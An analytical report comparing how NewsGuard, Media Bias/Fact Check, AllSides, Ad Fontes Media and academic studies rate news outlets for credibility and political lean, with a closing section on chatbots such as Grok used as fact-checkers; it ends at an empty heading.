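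Most of the gap between China Daily's 44.5 and Newsmax's 20 comes from the false-content criterion. Every criterion is worth a multiple of 2.5 points except false content, worth 22, and responsible reporting, worth 18. An outlet can therefore score 44.5 only by passing the false-content criterion and failing responsible reporting, and 20 only by failing both. China Daily gets 22 points for false content and 22.5 from the seven lighter criteria, while Newsmax gets all 20 of its points from those seven. If China Daily also failed the false-content criterion, it would score 22.5, only 2.5 points more than Newsmax.

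Changing the weights would not remove the problem, because the dispute is about one pass-fail judgment. With equal weights, China Daily would score 33 or 44 and Newsmax 22 or 33, depending on which lighter criteria each one passes. If the false-content criterion were worth 40 points, the scores would be about 57 and 15, so giving accuracy more weight would widen the gap.

NewsGuard's label for China Daily mentions misleading and unsubstantiated content, including denials of the considerable evidence of human rights violations against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that false or egregiously misleading claims did not appear often enough for China Daily to fail. Newsmax had published enough of them to fail, and one of NewsGuard's examples was an interview about the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis. In it, a safety consultant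 concluded from video that she was accelerating directly toward an immigration agent. Analyses by the Washington Post and the New York Times contradicted him.

Under NewsGuard's rules, a government-owned outlet can also fail for quoting its owner's false claims accurately but uncritically, especially if the outlet has no effective charter of independence. China Daily seems to fit that description well. The rule leaves room for discretion, but NewsGuard owes readers a fuller explanation of why China Daily did not fail here.

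Critics object that the most heavily weighted criterion is also among the most subjective, because it depends on what counts as an important topic and how much falsehood is too much. Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, brought up the ratings of Chinese outlets in a 2024 letter to technology platforms. The best objection is that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, so a government that suppresses evidence can protect its own newspaper's score. Skibinski conceded that China Daily may publish false claims that nobody can prove false, but argued that the alternative was to guess.

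This is a good defence of how NewsGuard treats a single claim, but a weaker defence of the score, because a claim that nobody can check lowers an outlet's score no more than a true one does. Newsmax works in a country where rival newspapers can examine the video and publish what they find, while China Daily faces much less scrutiny of this kind at home. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, proposed not rating Chinese outlets at all. NewsGuard could adopt a version of this fairly easily, since it already gives satire sites and user-content platforms a written label with no score.

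NewsGuard has a stronger case against the comparison itself. Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, and pointed out that Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily. "Twice as reliable" is also a misreading of the scale. Outlets earn points for nine different practices, so one with twice the points does not necessarily publish half as many falsehoods. NewsGuard calls both outlets in the comparison unreliable, and an advertiser who buys ads only on sites scoring above 60 would avoid both. The next section covers whether the lower average score for right-leaning outlets shows bias.

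Two studies of the social network Bluesky applied different cutoffs to NewsGuard's scores. *MurkySky* (2025) counts every outlet below 60 as unreliable. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts only outlets at 30 or lower as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream. At the scores in the complaint, the second study would count Newsmax as low-credibility and put China Daily in neither group. An outlet scoring exactly 60 would be reliable in the first study but not mainstream in the second.

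The Free Beacon has a stake in the ratings because NewsGuard rates it too, with a score of 80. It loses 7.5 points because it names its owner on its terms-of-service page, and 12.5 because it does not disclose its conservative perspective. Newsmax has a commercial interest because, as NewsGuard argued in its lawsuit, it competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that score higher. Complaints from interested parties can still be correct. NewsGuard's label had accused the Free Beacon of making a false claim about a partnership between Vot-ER, a nonprofit that helps doctors register patients to vote, and the health records company Epic. NewsGuard removed the accusation after the Free Beacon produced two web pages that supported its story. Skibinski did not admit an error and said the example had never affected the score.

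### Other rubrics for the same job

Media Bias/Fact Check also combines accuracy with disclosure, but it counts failures and treats zero as the best score. Under the rubric that Media Bias/Fact Check has used since January 2025, a reviewer scores an outlet from 0 to 10 on four categories and combines them:

score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

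In the site's own example, an outlet with four failed fact-checks and scores of 6, 7 and 6 in the other categories gets 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which counts as "Mixed". Disclosure makes up a quarter of the score, as at NewsGuard, and failed fact-checks have nearly twice the weight of NewsGuard's false-content criterion.

Even so, the formula can penalize falsehoods lightly. An outlet with ten failed fact-checks and perfect marks elsewhere scores 4.0, which is still "Mostly Factual" because that band runs up to 4.4. An outlet with no failed fact-checks that discloses nothing about itself scores 2.5 and gets the same label. The failed-checks category also stops at ten, so an eleventh failure doesn't change the score.

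Counting failures can also penalize prominent outlets, because fact-checkers look at them more often. The BBC appears more than 100 times in a database of web pages flagged for misinformation, according to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which describes how that nonprofit fact-checker combines ratings. Science Feedback attributes this to the BBC's large output and to guests who are not bound by its editorial rules. To compensate, it divides the count by a site's traffic. Media Bias/Fact Check makes no such adjustment, although it ignores errors that the outlet has corrected or that are more than five years old. Its reviewers also look for misinformation themselves, which should help with small outlets that no fact-checker has examined.

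The site's separate ten-point credibility rating also depends on political lean. An outlet in the "Least Biased" group gets three points, while an outlet rated Left or Right gets one point. Two outlets with identical factual records can therefore differ by two points because one is partisan. NewsGuard deducts points when an outlet hides its point of view, but not when it discloses it.

Pratelli and Petrocchi tested how far two rubrics lead to the same result, using 31 Italian outlets rated by both NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. Both raters passed 20 outlets and failed four, so they agreed on 77.4%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.42 because NewsGuard passed most of the outlets. The other seven outlets all passed at NewsGuard and failed at the Index, which suggests that the Index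 is simply stricter, at least with cut-offs of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for the Index.

The two researchers also matched the criteria by their definitions, and found a counterpart for all nine of NewsGuard's and for all but one of the Index's 15, the exception being its criterion on policies for readers' comments. They then checked how often matching criteria had the same result. Agreement was high on the articles themselves, at 97% for both sensational language and article bias, but low on disclosure, at 19% for funding and 23% for editorial principles.

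This is surprising, because anyone can look up whether a website names its owner, whereas bias is a matter of judgment. Pratelli and Petrocchi suspect that the raters trained their staff differently. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the raters use similar names for different tests. According to *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), the Index's funding criterion counts an outlet's sources of revenue, and its ownership criterion counts the decision-makers listed on the site. NewsGuard checks whether the outlet discloses who owns and funds it. A newspaper that names its one rich owner could therefore pass NewsGuard's test and score badly on the Index's.

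The comparison is small, and the researchers had rated the outlets for the Index themselves, at a different time and from different articles. Lists with similar criteria can also leave out the same things. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) identified 11 criteria by observing how people judge news sites, and NewsGuard's list covered seven of them, the most of any list it compared. Some of what people use is probably best left out of a rating. Ordinary users relied on writing style and website design more than experts did, and a dishonest outlet can pay for good design.

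### Six sets of ratings compared

A much larger comparison is more favourable to the raters. For *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin, Lasser and colleagues collected ratings of 11,520 websites from six sources: NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, the Iffy Index, a group of professional fact-checkers, and a set compiled by Lasser's team. They put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each pair of sources on the sites both had rated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

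The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and used principal component analysis to find the single scale that accounts for the most variation in the ratings. This scale explained 68% of the variance. They concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites, and published the scale as a combined rating, without NewsGuard's scores because its licence did not allow them.

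That conclusion is broadly right, but the 68% comes from 16 columns of ratings, not six independent judgments. Three of the six sources rated sites on several dimensions, and some of the columns are bound to resemble each other because the same people produced them. The Iffy Index is not independent either, since it draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. *Social media sharing by political elites* (Lasser and colleagues, 2022) built its set from academic and journalistic fact-checking lists. Lin's team also treated every site missing from the Iffy Index as reliable, which probably lowered the correlations. For example, whatdoesitmean.com received a perfect 1, though the fact-checkers had scored it 0.

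A high correlation across thousands of sites is compatible with serious disagreement about individual outlets, as some of the examples from Lin and colleagues show:

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| HuffPost | 0.83 | not rated | 0.52 | 0.72 |
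| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, scored 0.75 at Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with the fact-checkers. Its combined rating is almost the same as Fox News's, but these three sources broadly agree that Fox News is mediocre and disagree on whether Common Dreams is decent or close to worthless. A buyer who sees only the combined number would not know this. Publishing the spread of the ratings beside the average would be an easy improvement.

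The sources also use different parts of the scale. Under NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60, 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated would fail, compared with 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. Much of this gap comes from selection, because the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, most of them poor, and Ad Fontes Media rated 283, most of them good. But the sources also score the same outlets differently. Lin and colleagues list 12 outlets that both the fact-checkers and Media Bias/Fact Check rated. Six of them score at least 0.60 with Media Bias/Fact Check, but only three do with the fact-checkers, who put the Chicago Tribune below 0.60. NewsGuard's cut-off therefore has no particular meaning on the other sources' scales.

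Combining lists still requires these choices. Science Feedback merges about 30 sources, and an analyst had to turn some verbal descriptions into numbers. For example, a French magazine remarked that the German tabloid Bild's circulation was more impressive than its quality, and the analyst scored this as 0.5. Science Feedback also includes Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media both directly and through Lin's combined rating, so those two raters count twice.

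### Stable scores and unstable labels

Researchers who track sharing over several years need to know that changes in their results come from the people they study, not from the ratings. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined how NewsGuard's database had changed since 2019 in nine countries. They found that its ratings and coverage had been relatively stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada.

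NewsGuard's average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6 between 2019 and 2024, according to the summary on Giglietto's website. During that time NewsGuard added about 137 sites a month, many of which scored badly, and mostly did not lower the scores of existing outlets. The lower average therefore does not by itself show that journalism deteriorated.

Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a rater can make the same mistake every year. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), a set of conference slides by Lühring's team, praises NewsGuard's coverage but adds that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". According to the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, the team did check coverage by hand in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that NewsGuard had missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic.

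The cut-off causes more trouble than the scores. Suppose politicians in one party share 100 links, eight to a popular newspaper that scores 62.5 and 92 to outlets with high scores. The newspaper then fails one more five-point criterion and drops to 57.5, below the cut-off. The average score of the party's links falls by only 0.4 points, but the share of "untrustworthy" links jumps from zero to 8%, even though the politicians haven't changed their behaviour.

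Lühring's team repeated Lasser's 2022 study of politicians' tweets using six versions of NewsGuard's database from different dates. *US politicians tweet far more misinformation than those in the UK*, the original researchers' article in The Conversation, had reported that about 4% of Republicans' links led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.4% of Democrats'. The team's results were stable with average scores, but with the pass/fail label the Republicans' share was 2–3% under some versions and 8% under another. In Germany, the share for the far-right party AfD roughly doubled with the 2024 version, almost entirely because Bild's website had crossed the cut-off.

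The comparison between parties may well hold despite this, since a tenfold gap leaves plenty of room for error. A claim that one party's sharing has doubled is much less reliable, because re-rating one tabloid can create the apparent increase. Lühring and colleagues recommend using the full score where possible. A researcher who needs a label can match each link to the outlet's rating from the month the link was posted.

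A single cut-off also affects countries differently. The average score in the database is 77 for German sources, which is a pass, and 57 for American sources, which is a fail. Part of the difference seems to be real, because American sources still score lower after allowing for coverage and timing. But about three-quarters of the sources in the database are American, and these include many small partisan sites that lack the editorial practices NewsGuard rewards.

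### Judging an article by its publisher

All of these scores are for whole outlets, so a researcher who applies them to individual articles will misjudge some. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint stories from better sources such as the Associated Press, so the same story gets a high score on one site and a low score on another.

The error can be large even if the outlet scores are perfectly fair. Suppose a good site and a bad site each publish 100 articles, of which two are false on the good site and 20 on the bad one. A program that labels everything from the good site true and everything from the bad site false will be right about 98 of the good site's articles but only 20 of the bad site's, or 59% overall. A program that called every article true would be right 89% of the time. The publisher is still useful information, since a random article from the bad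 site is ten times as likely to be false. That is a reason to check the article, but it doesn't show that the article is false.

Outlet scores are better suited to comparing large groups of readers, since nobody can check millions of articles and many individual errors may cancel out. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of how misinformation spreads on social media, uses NewsGuard's scores but sensibly refers to content from low-scoring outlets as "low-NG content" and states that the scores do not measure the accuracy of individual articles.

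The method also misses anything without a link to a rated site, including false claims that people write in their own words. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, only 8.7% of posts contained a link, and NewsGuard had scored the source for about 16% of those, so the credibility scores covered roughly one post in 70.

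## How political lean is rated, and whether ratings favour one side

To rate an outlet as left or right of centre, a rater must first decide where the centre is. The main raters decided this in quite different ways, and their choices also affect the long-running argument over whether credibility scores favour the left.

### How the main methods work

Ad Fontes Media has panels of left-, centre- and right-leaning analysts score individual articles from −42 to +42. They consider the political positions an article advocates, the words it uses for issues and opponents, and what it leaves out. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues write in the company's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, updated in July 2026, that a website needs at least 15 rated articles to count as fully rated. If a panel's scores fall within an eight-point range, the company averages them. If they are still further apart after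 the analysts discuss them, the article goes to a second panel.

The extra weight that Ad Fontes Media gives to highly biased articles can move an outlet out of the centre. Suppose a newspaper has eight news reports rated 0 and two opinion columns rated +20. The plain average is +4, inside the band from −6 to +6 that the company calls "Middle or Balanced Bias". If each column counted three times as much as a report, the newspaper would score +8.6, to the right of that band. Otero and colleagues attribute the leans of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal largely to their opinion sections.

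AllSides rates political lean in two main ways. In an editorial review, six to nine reviewers look through an outlet's homepage and up to six months of older material, discuss their findings, and each choose a rating from −6 to +6. In a blind survey of the public, AllSides averages the answers within each political group and then averages the groups, so a large group of liberal respondents can't outvote a small group of conservatives.

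AllSides gives a review full weight for seven months, then reduces the weight to 55% at 15 months and 10% at 24 months. A review's age alone can change an outlet's label. If a new editorial review rates an outlet −1.6 and a new survey rates it 0, the average is −0.8, which is Center. If the survey is 15 months old instead, an ordinary weighted average is −1.03, which is Lean Left.

Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet from −10 to +10 in four categories, and its current methodology combines them as follows:

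lean = 0.35 × economic views + 0.35 × social views + 0.15 × news balance + 0.15 × editorial bias

In Media Bias/Fact Check's own example, an outlet with scores of −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 gets an overall score of about −4.3, or Left-Center. *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (Etta, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier method, a plain average of four scores from 0 to 10. One of the four was for facts and sourcing, so sloppy reporting made an outlet count as more biased. The site has used the new formula since January 2025, but only for outlets it reviews or re-reviews, so older ratings may still reflect the old one.

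Academic researchers often ignore the articles and look at who shares them. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored over 129,000 websites from the links that these people posted between 2011 and 2022:

lean = (R − D) / (R + D)

R is the share of Republicans in the panel who ever linked to the website, and D is the same share for Democrats. A website that only Republicans linked to scores +1. CNN scores −0.132, so Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to link to it.

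### Where each method puts the centre

| Rater | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|
| Ad Fontes Media | Midway between the current positions of elected officials in the two US parties, or a balance of both sides |
| AllSides | No lean on average, when left, centre and right judges count equally |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | A mixed economy, balanced social values and balanced coverage |
| Yang and colleagues | Republicans and Democrats equally likely to share the site |

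The political centres used by Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media can diverge. Media Bias/Fact Check counts free trade as a right-wing position on its economic scale, under "Classical Liberalism" at +5. Ad Fontes Media bases its scale on what officials currently believe, and Republican leaders have defended high tariffs under Donald Trump. A newspaper that attacks tariffs as interference with free markets would therefore move right on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale and probably left on Ad Fontes Media's.

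A centre defined by the parties' positions also moves when they do. If one party wants a top tax rate of 50% and the other wants 30%, a newspaper that campaigns for 40% is exactly in the centre. If the parties want 40% and 20% ten years later, the same newspaper, still campaigning for 40%, now agrees with the party of the left. A centre fixed to a list of doctrines avoids this problem but grows out of date. No fact about the newspaper can show which centre is correct, so the choice is editorial.

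A centre based on American politics makes sense for American readers because it shows where an outlet stands relative to the candidates on their ballot, but it works less well abroad. Media Bias/Fact Check's list of left and right positions, *Left vs. Right Bias*, puts support for universal healthcare on the left, though the list comes with a warning that it takes an American perspective. In Britain, where Conservative governments have run a tax-funded health service for decades, that support is weak evidence of a newspaper's lean. Ad Fontes Media has rated foreign outlets against their own country's politics since March 2025. This is an improvement, but the company requires its analysts to live in the United States, so they learn German politics from a study guide and may read German articles through translation software.

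Sharing-based measures still require someone to choose where the centre is, even though nobody has to judge an article. The average Democrat in Yang's panel linked to 74.9 different websites and the average Republican to 54.5, so a website that made up the same proportion of each party's sharing would score −0.16. CNN is left of centre if the centre is zero, as Yang and colleagues define it, but slightly right of centre if the centre is −0.16. They acknowledge that their formula ignores the difference in sharing habits, and they publish the figures needed to adjust for it.

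Geography affects these scores too. The website of News 9, an Oklahoma City news outlet, scores +0.297, and Wicked Local, a local news site in Massachusetts, scores −0.387, almost three times as far from zero as CNN. This could be because Oklahoma is Republican and Massachusetts is Democratic, even if both sites mostly cover non-political local news. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) calculated an outlet's audience lean separately for each country, so one outlet can have several scores. Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources* describes three measures of this kind, one of which scores a site zero if followers of Trump and Hillary Clinton shared it equally in 2016. It warns that none of them is meant to describe "what 'center' might really mean".

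An outlet can also be rated near the centre without being neutral. In 2023, Joe Rogan's podcast was closer to the middle of Ad Fontes Media's chart than the Wall Street Journal. The company explained in a letter to Poynter (2023) that its analysts had found strongly right-wing and strongly left-wing episodes, which offset each other, whereas the Journal's biased articles were on the right. Media Bias/Fact Check's formula also lets opposing scores cancel out. A libertarian magazine with +7.5 on economics, −7.5 on social issues and no slant in the other two categories would score zero and count as "Least Biased", despite having stronger opinions than most newspapers. AllSides says in *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) that a Center outlet may not be neutral, reasonable or even credible.

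Buyers tend to treat the centre of the chart as safe, and Media Bias/Fact Check encourages this by awarding extra credibility points for a centre rating. Most of the material is also in the centre. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2023), in *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook*, used 19,050 articles that Ad Fontes Media had rated, and 58% of them fell between −6 and +6.

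AllSides makes the boldest claim about its centre, that its ratings reflect ["the average judgment of all Americans"]. But it gives each political group an equal vote, which produces the national average only if the groups are equally large. People can also sign up for its surveys, and those who do are probably more interested in media bias than most Americans. It would be more accurate to say that the ratings reflect the average judgment of a politically balanced panel, which is still a respectable basis for them.

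### Averaging the raters

Ground News, an aggregator that gathers articles from more than 40,000 outlets, does not rate lean from scratch. According to CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025), it relies on AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. Combining raters is a good way to reduce their individual mistakes, but it does nothing about a mistake they all make. Once everyone has agreed on a centre, an average of several ratings consists of:

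average rating = true lean + shared error + average of the individual errors

Suppose an outlet's true lean is 0 and three raters put it at −3, −2 and −1. Averaging the ratings cancels the raters' individual errors of −1, 0 and +1 but not the error of −2 they share, so the average is −2.

The three raters could easily share errors, because they are all American, judge mainly published articles and use the same political vocabulary. Correlations between their ratings can't rule this out, because a correlation stays the same if all of a rater's scores shift equally in one direction. The raters mostly agree on the order of outlets but disagree about how far they are from the centre. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) compared hand-coded ideology scores for a few outlets with two of the raters and found correlations of 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.95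 with Ad Fontes Media. But Fox News was at 8.0 out of 10 on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, which it calls extreme, and at 11.24 out of 42 on Ad Fontes Media's, in the category next to the middle.

Ground News uses the ratings to show what share of a story's coverage comes from each side. For a September 2025 story about Florida ending school vaccine mandates, it listed 69 articles, 55% from the centre, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. The left group included the Associated Press, a news agency whose reports many other outlets reprint. If all three raters had placed the agency slightly too far left, a widely reported story would look left-wing to readers.

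### The gap between left and right

Conservatives complain mainly about the raters' credibility scores, which are lower on average for right-leaning outlets. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, has cited the gap in NewsGuard's averages as evidence that the company is biased.

Left-leaning sources score higher on average than right-leaning ones in NewsGuard's database. Their average is nearly twice as high in Germany and Austria, and the Complexity Science Hub reports a similar pattern in the United States. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) examined links posted on Twitter and found that the right cited lower-scoring outlets than the left in all six countries for which it had NewsGuard's scores.

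Media Bias/Fact Check also lists more right-leaning than left-leaning sources as low-credibility, 1,231 compared with 527. The site attributes this to volume, because users submit more right-wing sites for review. Volume can't fully explain the gap, because the site has rated about 1.3 times as many sources Right or Right-Center as Left or Left-Center, but 2.3 times as many low-credibility sources are on the right. Its other explanation, which may be better, is that it has documented more than 1,000 websites from right-leaning networks that imitate local newspapers. If many of these are included, a judgment about a few operators is counted hundreds of times.

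A gap between the average scores of left- and right-leaning outlets does not by itself prove that a rater is biased, because it could come from a real difference in quality, the rater's bias, or both. Right-leaning outlets might score 20 points lower because they really are 20 points worse, or because a biased rater marked them down when the two sides were equally good.

The gap in credibility scores between left- and right-leaning outlets also depends on how the outlets' political lean is rated. Suppose two large newspapers score 95, two left-wing activist sites score 55 and the right-leaning outlets average 60. If the newspapers are rated left-leaning, the left averages 75, which is 15 points above the right. Rating them centrist instead lowers the left's average to 55, five points below the right, even though every outlet's credibility score is the same. *Friends as Sensors*, which found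 low scores concentrated among right-leaning outlets, took both the scores and the outlets' political orientation from NewsGuard.

NewsGuard's defenders point out that it has scored Fox News above MSNBC, a liberal rival. This disproves the accusation that conservative outlets can't get good scores, but NewsGuard could still be scoring them lower than they deserve. If Fox News deserved to be 20 points ahead and NewsGuard took 10 points from every conservative outlet, Fox News would still come out ahead.

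Advocacy groups' accusations of bias in opposite directions don't show that the raters are fair, although defenders also often cite them as evidence. A football referee who gives one team three undeserved penalties will still hear complaints from both sets of fans. Organisations with an interest in the result will object to a fair rating as well as an unfair one.

### Asking Republicans to judge

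A better test is to have a politically balanced panel, or a panel of Republicans, judge the same outlets. If the gap disappears, the original raters probably favoured the left. If it remains, hostility to conservatives can't be the main explanation.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran a well-known test of this kind, *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). They asked two samples of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, how much they trusted 60 news sources, which included mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites and sites that published outright fabrications. Democrats and Republicans both trusted the mainstream outlets most, although the difference was smaller among Republicans. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

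This is strong evidence that fact-checkers' general ranking of outlets is not just a liberal preference. But the three groups of outlets were so different that anyone who can tell a national newspaper from a hoax site would produce a high correlation. The argument over bias is mostly about outlets in between, such as Newsmax and Common Dreams.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Joe Biden's to be suspended later, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Trump's supporters also shared far more links to low-quality news sites than Biden's did. This held when politically balanced panels decided which sites were low-quality,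 and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found similar patterns in data collected from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

The study is about suspensions, and its main point is that a neutral rule can affect one side more than the other. If a platform suspends everyone who posts ten links to hoax sites, and 20% of one side's supporters do so compared with 5% of the other's, it will suspend the first group at four times the rate of the second without knowing anyone's politics. MIT Sloan (2024) wrote that the imbalance "does not constitute evidence" of bias in the platforms' policies. This doesn't establish that the policies were fair, because a platform could punish one side too harshly even if the two sides did behave differently.

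The libertarian magazine Reason anticipated the objection that such results depend on who defines misinformation. The Republican-only panel is a good answer to the accusation that liberals set the definition, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap. Republicans might agree that right-wing sites are worse on average but think the professionals exaggerate the difference. Somebody could test this by taking pairs of left- and right-leaning outlets that the Republican panel rated equally and checking whether the professional rater also scored them equally.

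The more serious objection is that ordinary people may be repeating reputations. Most of them have never read an obscure website and will distrust it because they don't recognise the name. Pennycook and Rand found that the public's ratings became much less useful when they excluded people who were unfamiliar with a source, so a good deal of the ratings' usefulness came from people distrusting sources they didn't know. Unfamiliarity is often a reasonable guide, since hoax sites are seldom famous, but it would also count against a careful new conservative site. If the right has more small websites than the left, distrust of unfamiliar names could produce part of the gap without anyone judging the journalism. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* reports similar results with fact-checkers and with balanced panels of laypeople, but the same objection applies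 if the laypeople were judging names.

Judging individual posts avoids much of this problem. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes on X, where a post counts as misleading only if a varied group of users agrees that it is. Posts by Republicans were flagged 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats, and Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Volunteers still choose which posts to write notes on, so the exact ratio may be off. But X users judging posts found a gap in the same direction as the one in outlet ratings, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to either outlets' reputations or NewsGuard's staff.

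### What the 2025 NewsGuard study tested

According to the press release for Lühring and colleagues' study of NewsGuard's database, the study found no bias against conservative outlets. Lühring was more cautious, saying it "seems unlikely" that NewsGuard has an inherent bias in choosing or rating conservative sources.

The study's evidence is strongest on which outlets NewsGuard chose to rate. A rater could make one side look bad by seeking out its worst websites, but the team's manual checks found that the sites missing from the database did not favour any ideology. The evidence on the scores themselves is weaker. Lühring attributes the low scores of right-leaning American outlets to the many small sites among them that lack the editorial practices NewsGuard rewards. That is probably true, but it assumes that NewsGuard's analysts apply the criteria equally strictly to both sides, which critics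 dispute. To test this, independent analysts would need to re-rate a sample of outlets without knowing NewsGuard's ratings.

If more small sites are on the right, and small sites are less likely to name their owners and publish corrections, right-leaning sites will lose more points under a rule requiring both, even if the analyst applies it evenly. A critic and a defender of the ratings can accept every number in the database and still disagree about whether the rubric is biased or accurately measures bad practice, because they disagree about whether the practice deserves the penalty.

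Comparing countries gives some further evidence against a general bias against conservatives. *Social media sharing by political elites* found that mainstream conservative politicians in Britain and Germany, unlike American Republicans, shared sources of only slightly lower quality than their counterparts on the left did. If raters marked outlets down for being conservative, the gap should have been large there too. Right-leaning sources in Germany do have a very low average rating, but that average counts an obscure fringe site as much as a national newspaper, and mainstream politicians may seldom link to fringe sites. NewsGuard employs different analysts in different countries, though, so a fair German team wouldn't prove that the American one is fair.

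## AI models as fact-checkers and as the thing checked

PolitiFact needs a writer and at least three editors to reach a verdict, but an AI model can produce one in seconds. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to the AI models Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Chatbots also answer ordinary questions about news and elections, so several organisations now check chatbots as well as politicians and newspapers.

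### The steps of an automated fact-check

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about this post: "Burglaries in Springfield have doubled since the new mayor cut the police budget." The model has to find the claim, retrieve evidence, weigh the sources and give a verdict. At each step the developer has made choices that the user doesn't see.

The first is the prompt, the developer's written instruction to the model. The post contains a claim about burglaries, another about the budget, and a hint that one caused the other. If the developer asks about the post's central claim, the model will probably give a verdict on the burglaries alone. The prompt also determines how much context the model gets, such as who made the claim and when.

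The model can take its evidence from its training, a web search, or a search of sources the developer picked. Say the police recorded 400 burglaries in the year before the cut and 620 in the year after, a rise of 55%. A model that finds these figures can mark "doubled" as wrong, but if it searches only news sites and social media, it may find a dozen posts repeating the claim and no figures.

The model then has to decide which source to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 models do this. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which detail was right. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the answer shifted. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media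 users. That order is reasonable when nothing else is known, although it would lead a model to believe a government that lies. But the preference could reverse if the less credible source's version appeared more than once. In the Springfield case, a dozen copies of one false post might outweigh the police. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

The last choices are which labels to use and when the model should abstain. If the only labels are true and false, a 55% rise makes the Springfield claim "False", but on PolitiFact's scale the claim might be "Half True". Models also differ greatly in how likely they are to abstain. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, there was no reason to favour either table, so abstaining was the sensible answer. Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability of 59.4%, while OLMo-2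 32B, a model of the same size, gave it 0.2%.

A user could check some of this if the answer listed its evidence, but Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Products that already do this

Grok is the most visible AI product used for fact-checking, and the evidence on its accuracy discussed below comes from academics. Snopes's chatbot, FactBot, draws on the site's archive of fact-checks. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) cite FactBot as an example of professionals trying language models for political fact-checking despite little evidence that the models are reliable enough.

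X also lets AI accounts write Community Notes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, any user with a verified phone number and email address can build one, unless they already belong to the programme, and X cannot see how the developer built it. AI accounts wrote about 11% of the notes that received "helpful" status in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

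Some good evidence suggests that users like AI-written notes on X. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that AI writers outperformed humans. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) also compared user ratings of AI-written and human-written notes. X requires a varied group of users to approve each note, which is a sensible safeguard against one-sided notes. But the ratings measure helpfulness, and a clear, well-written note can still be wrong. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) found that professional fact-checkers see AI writers as a support and not a replacement, though fact-checkers have an obvious interest in that answer.

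### What the PolitiFact test measured

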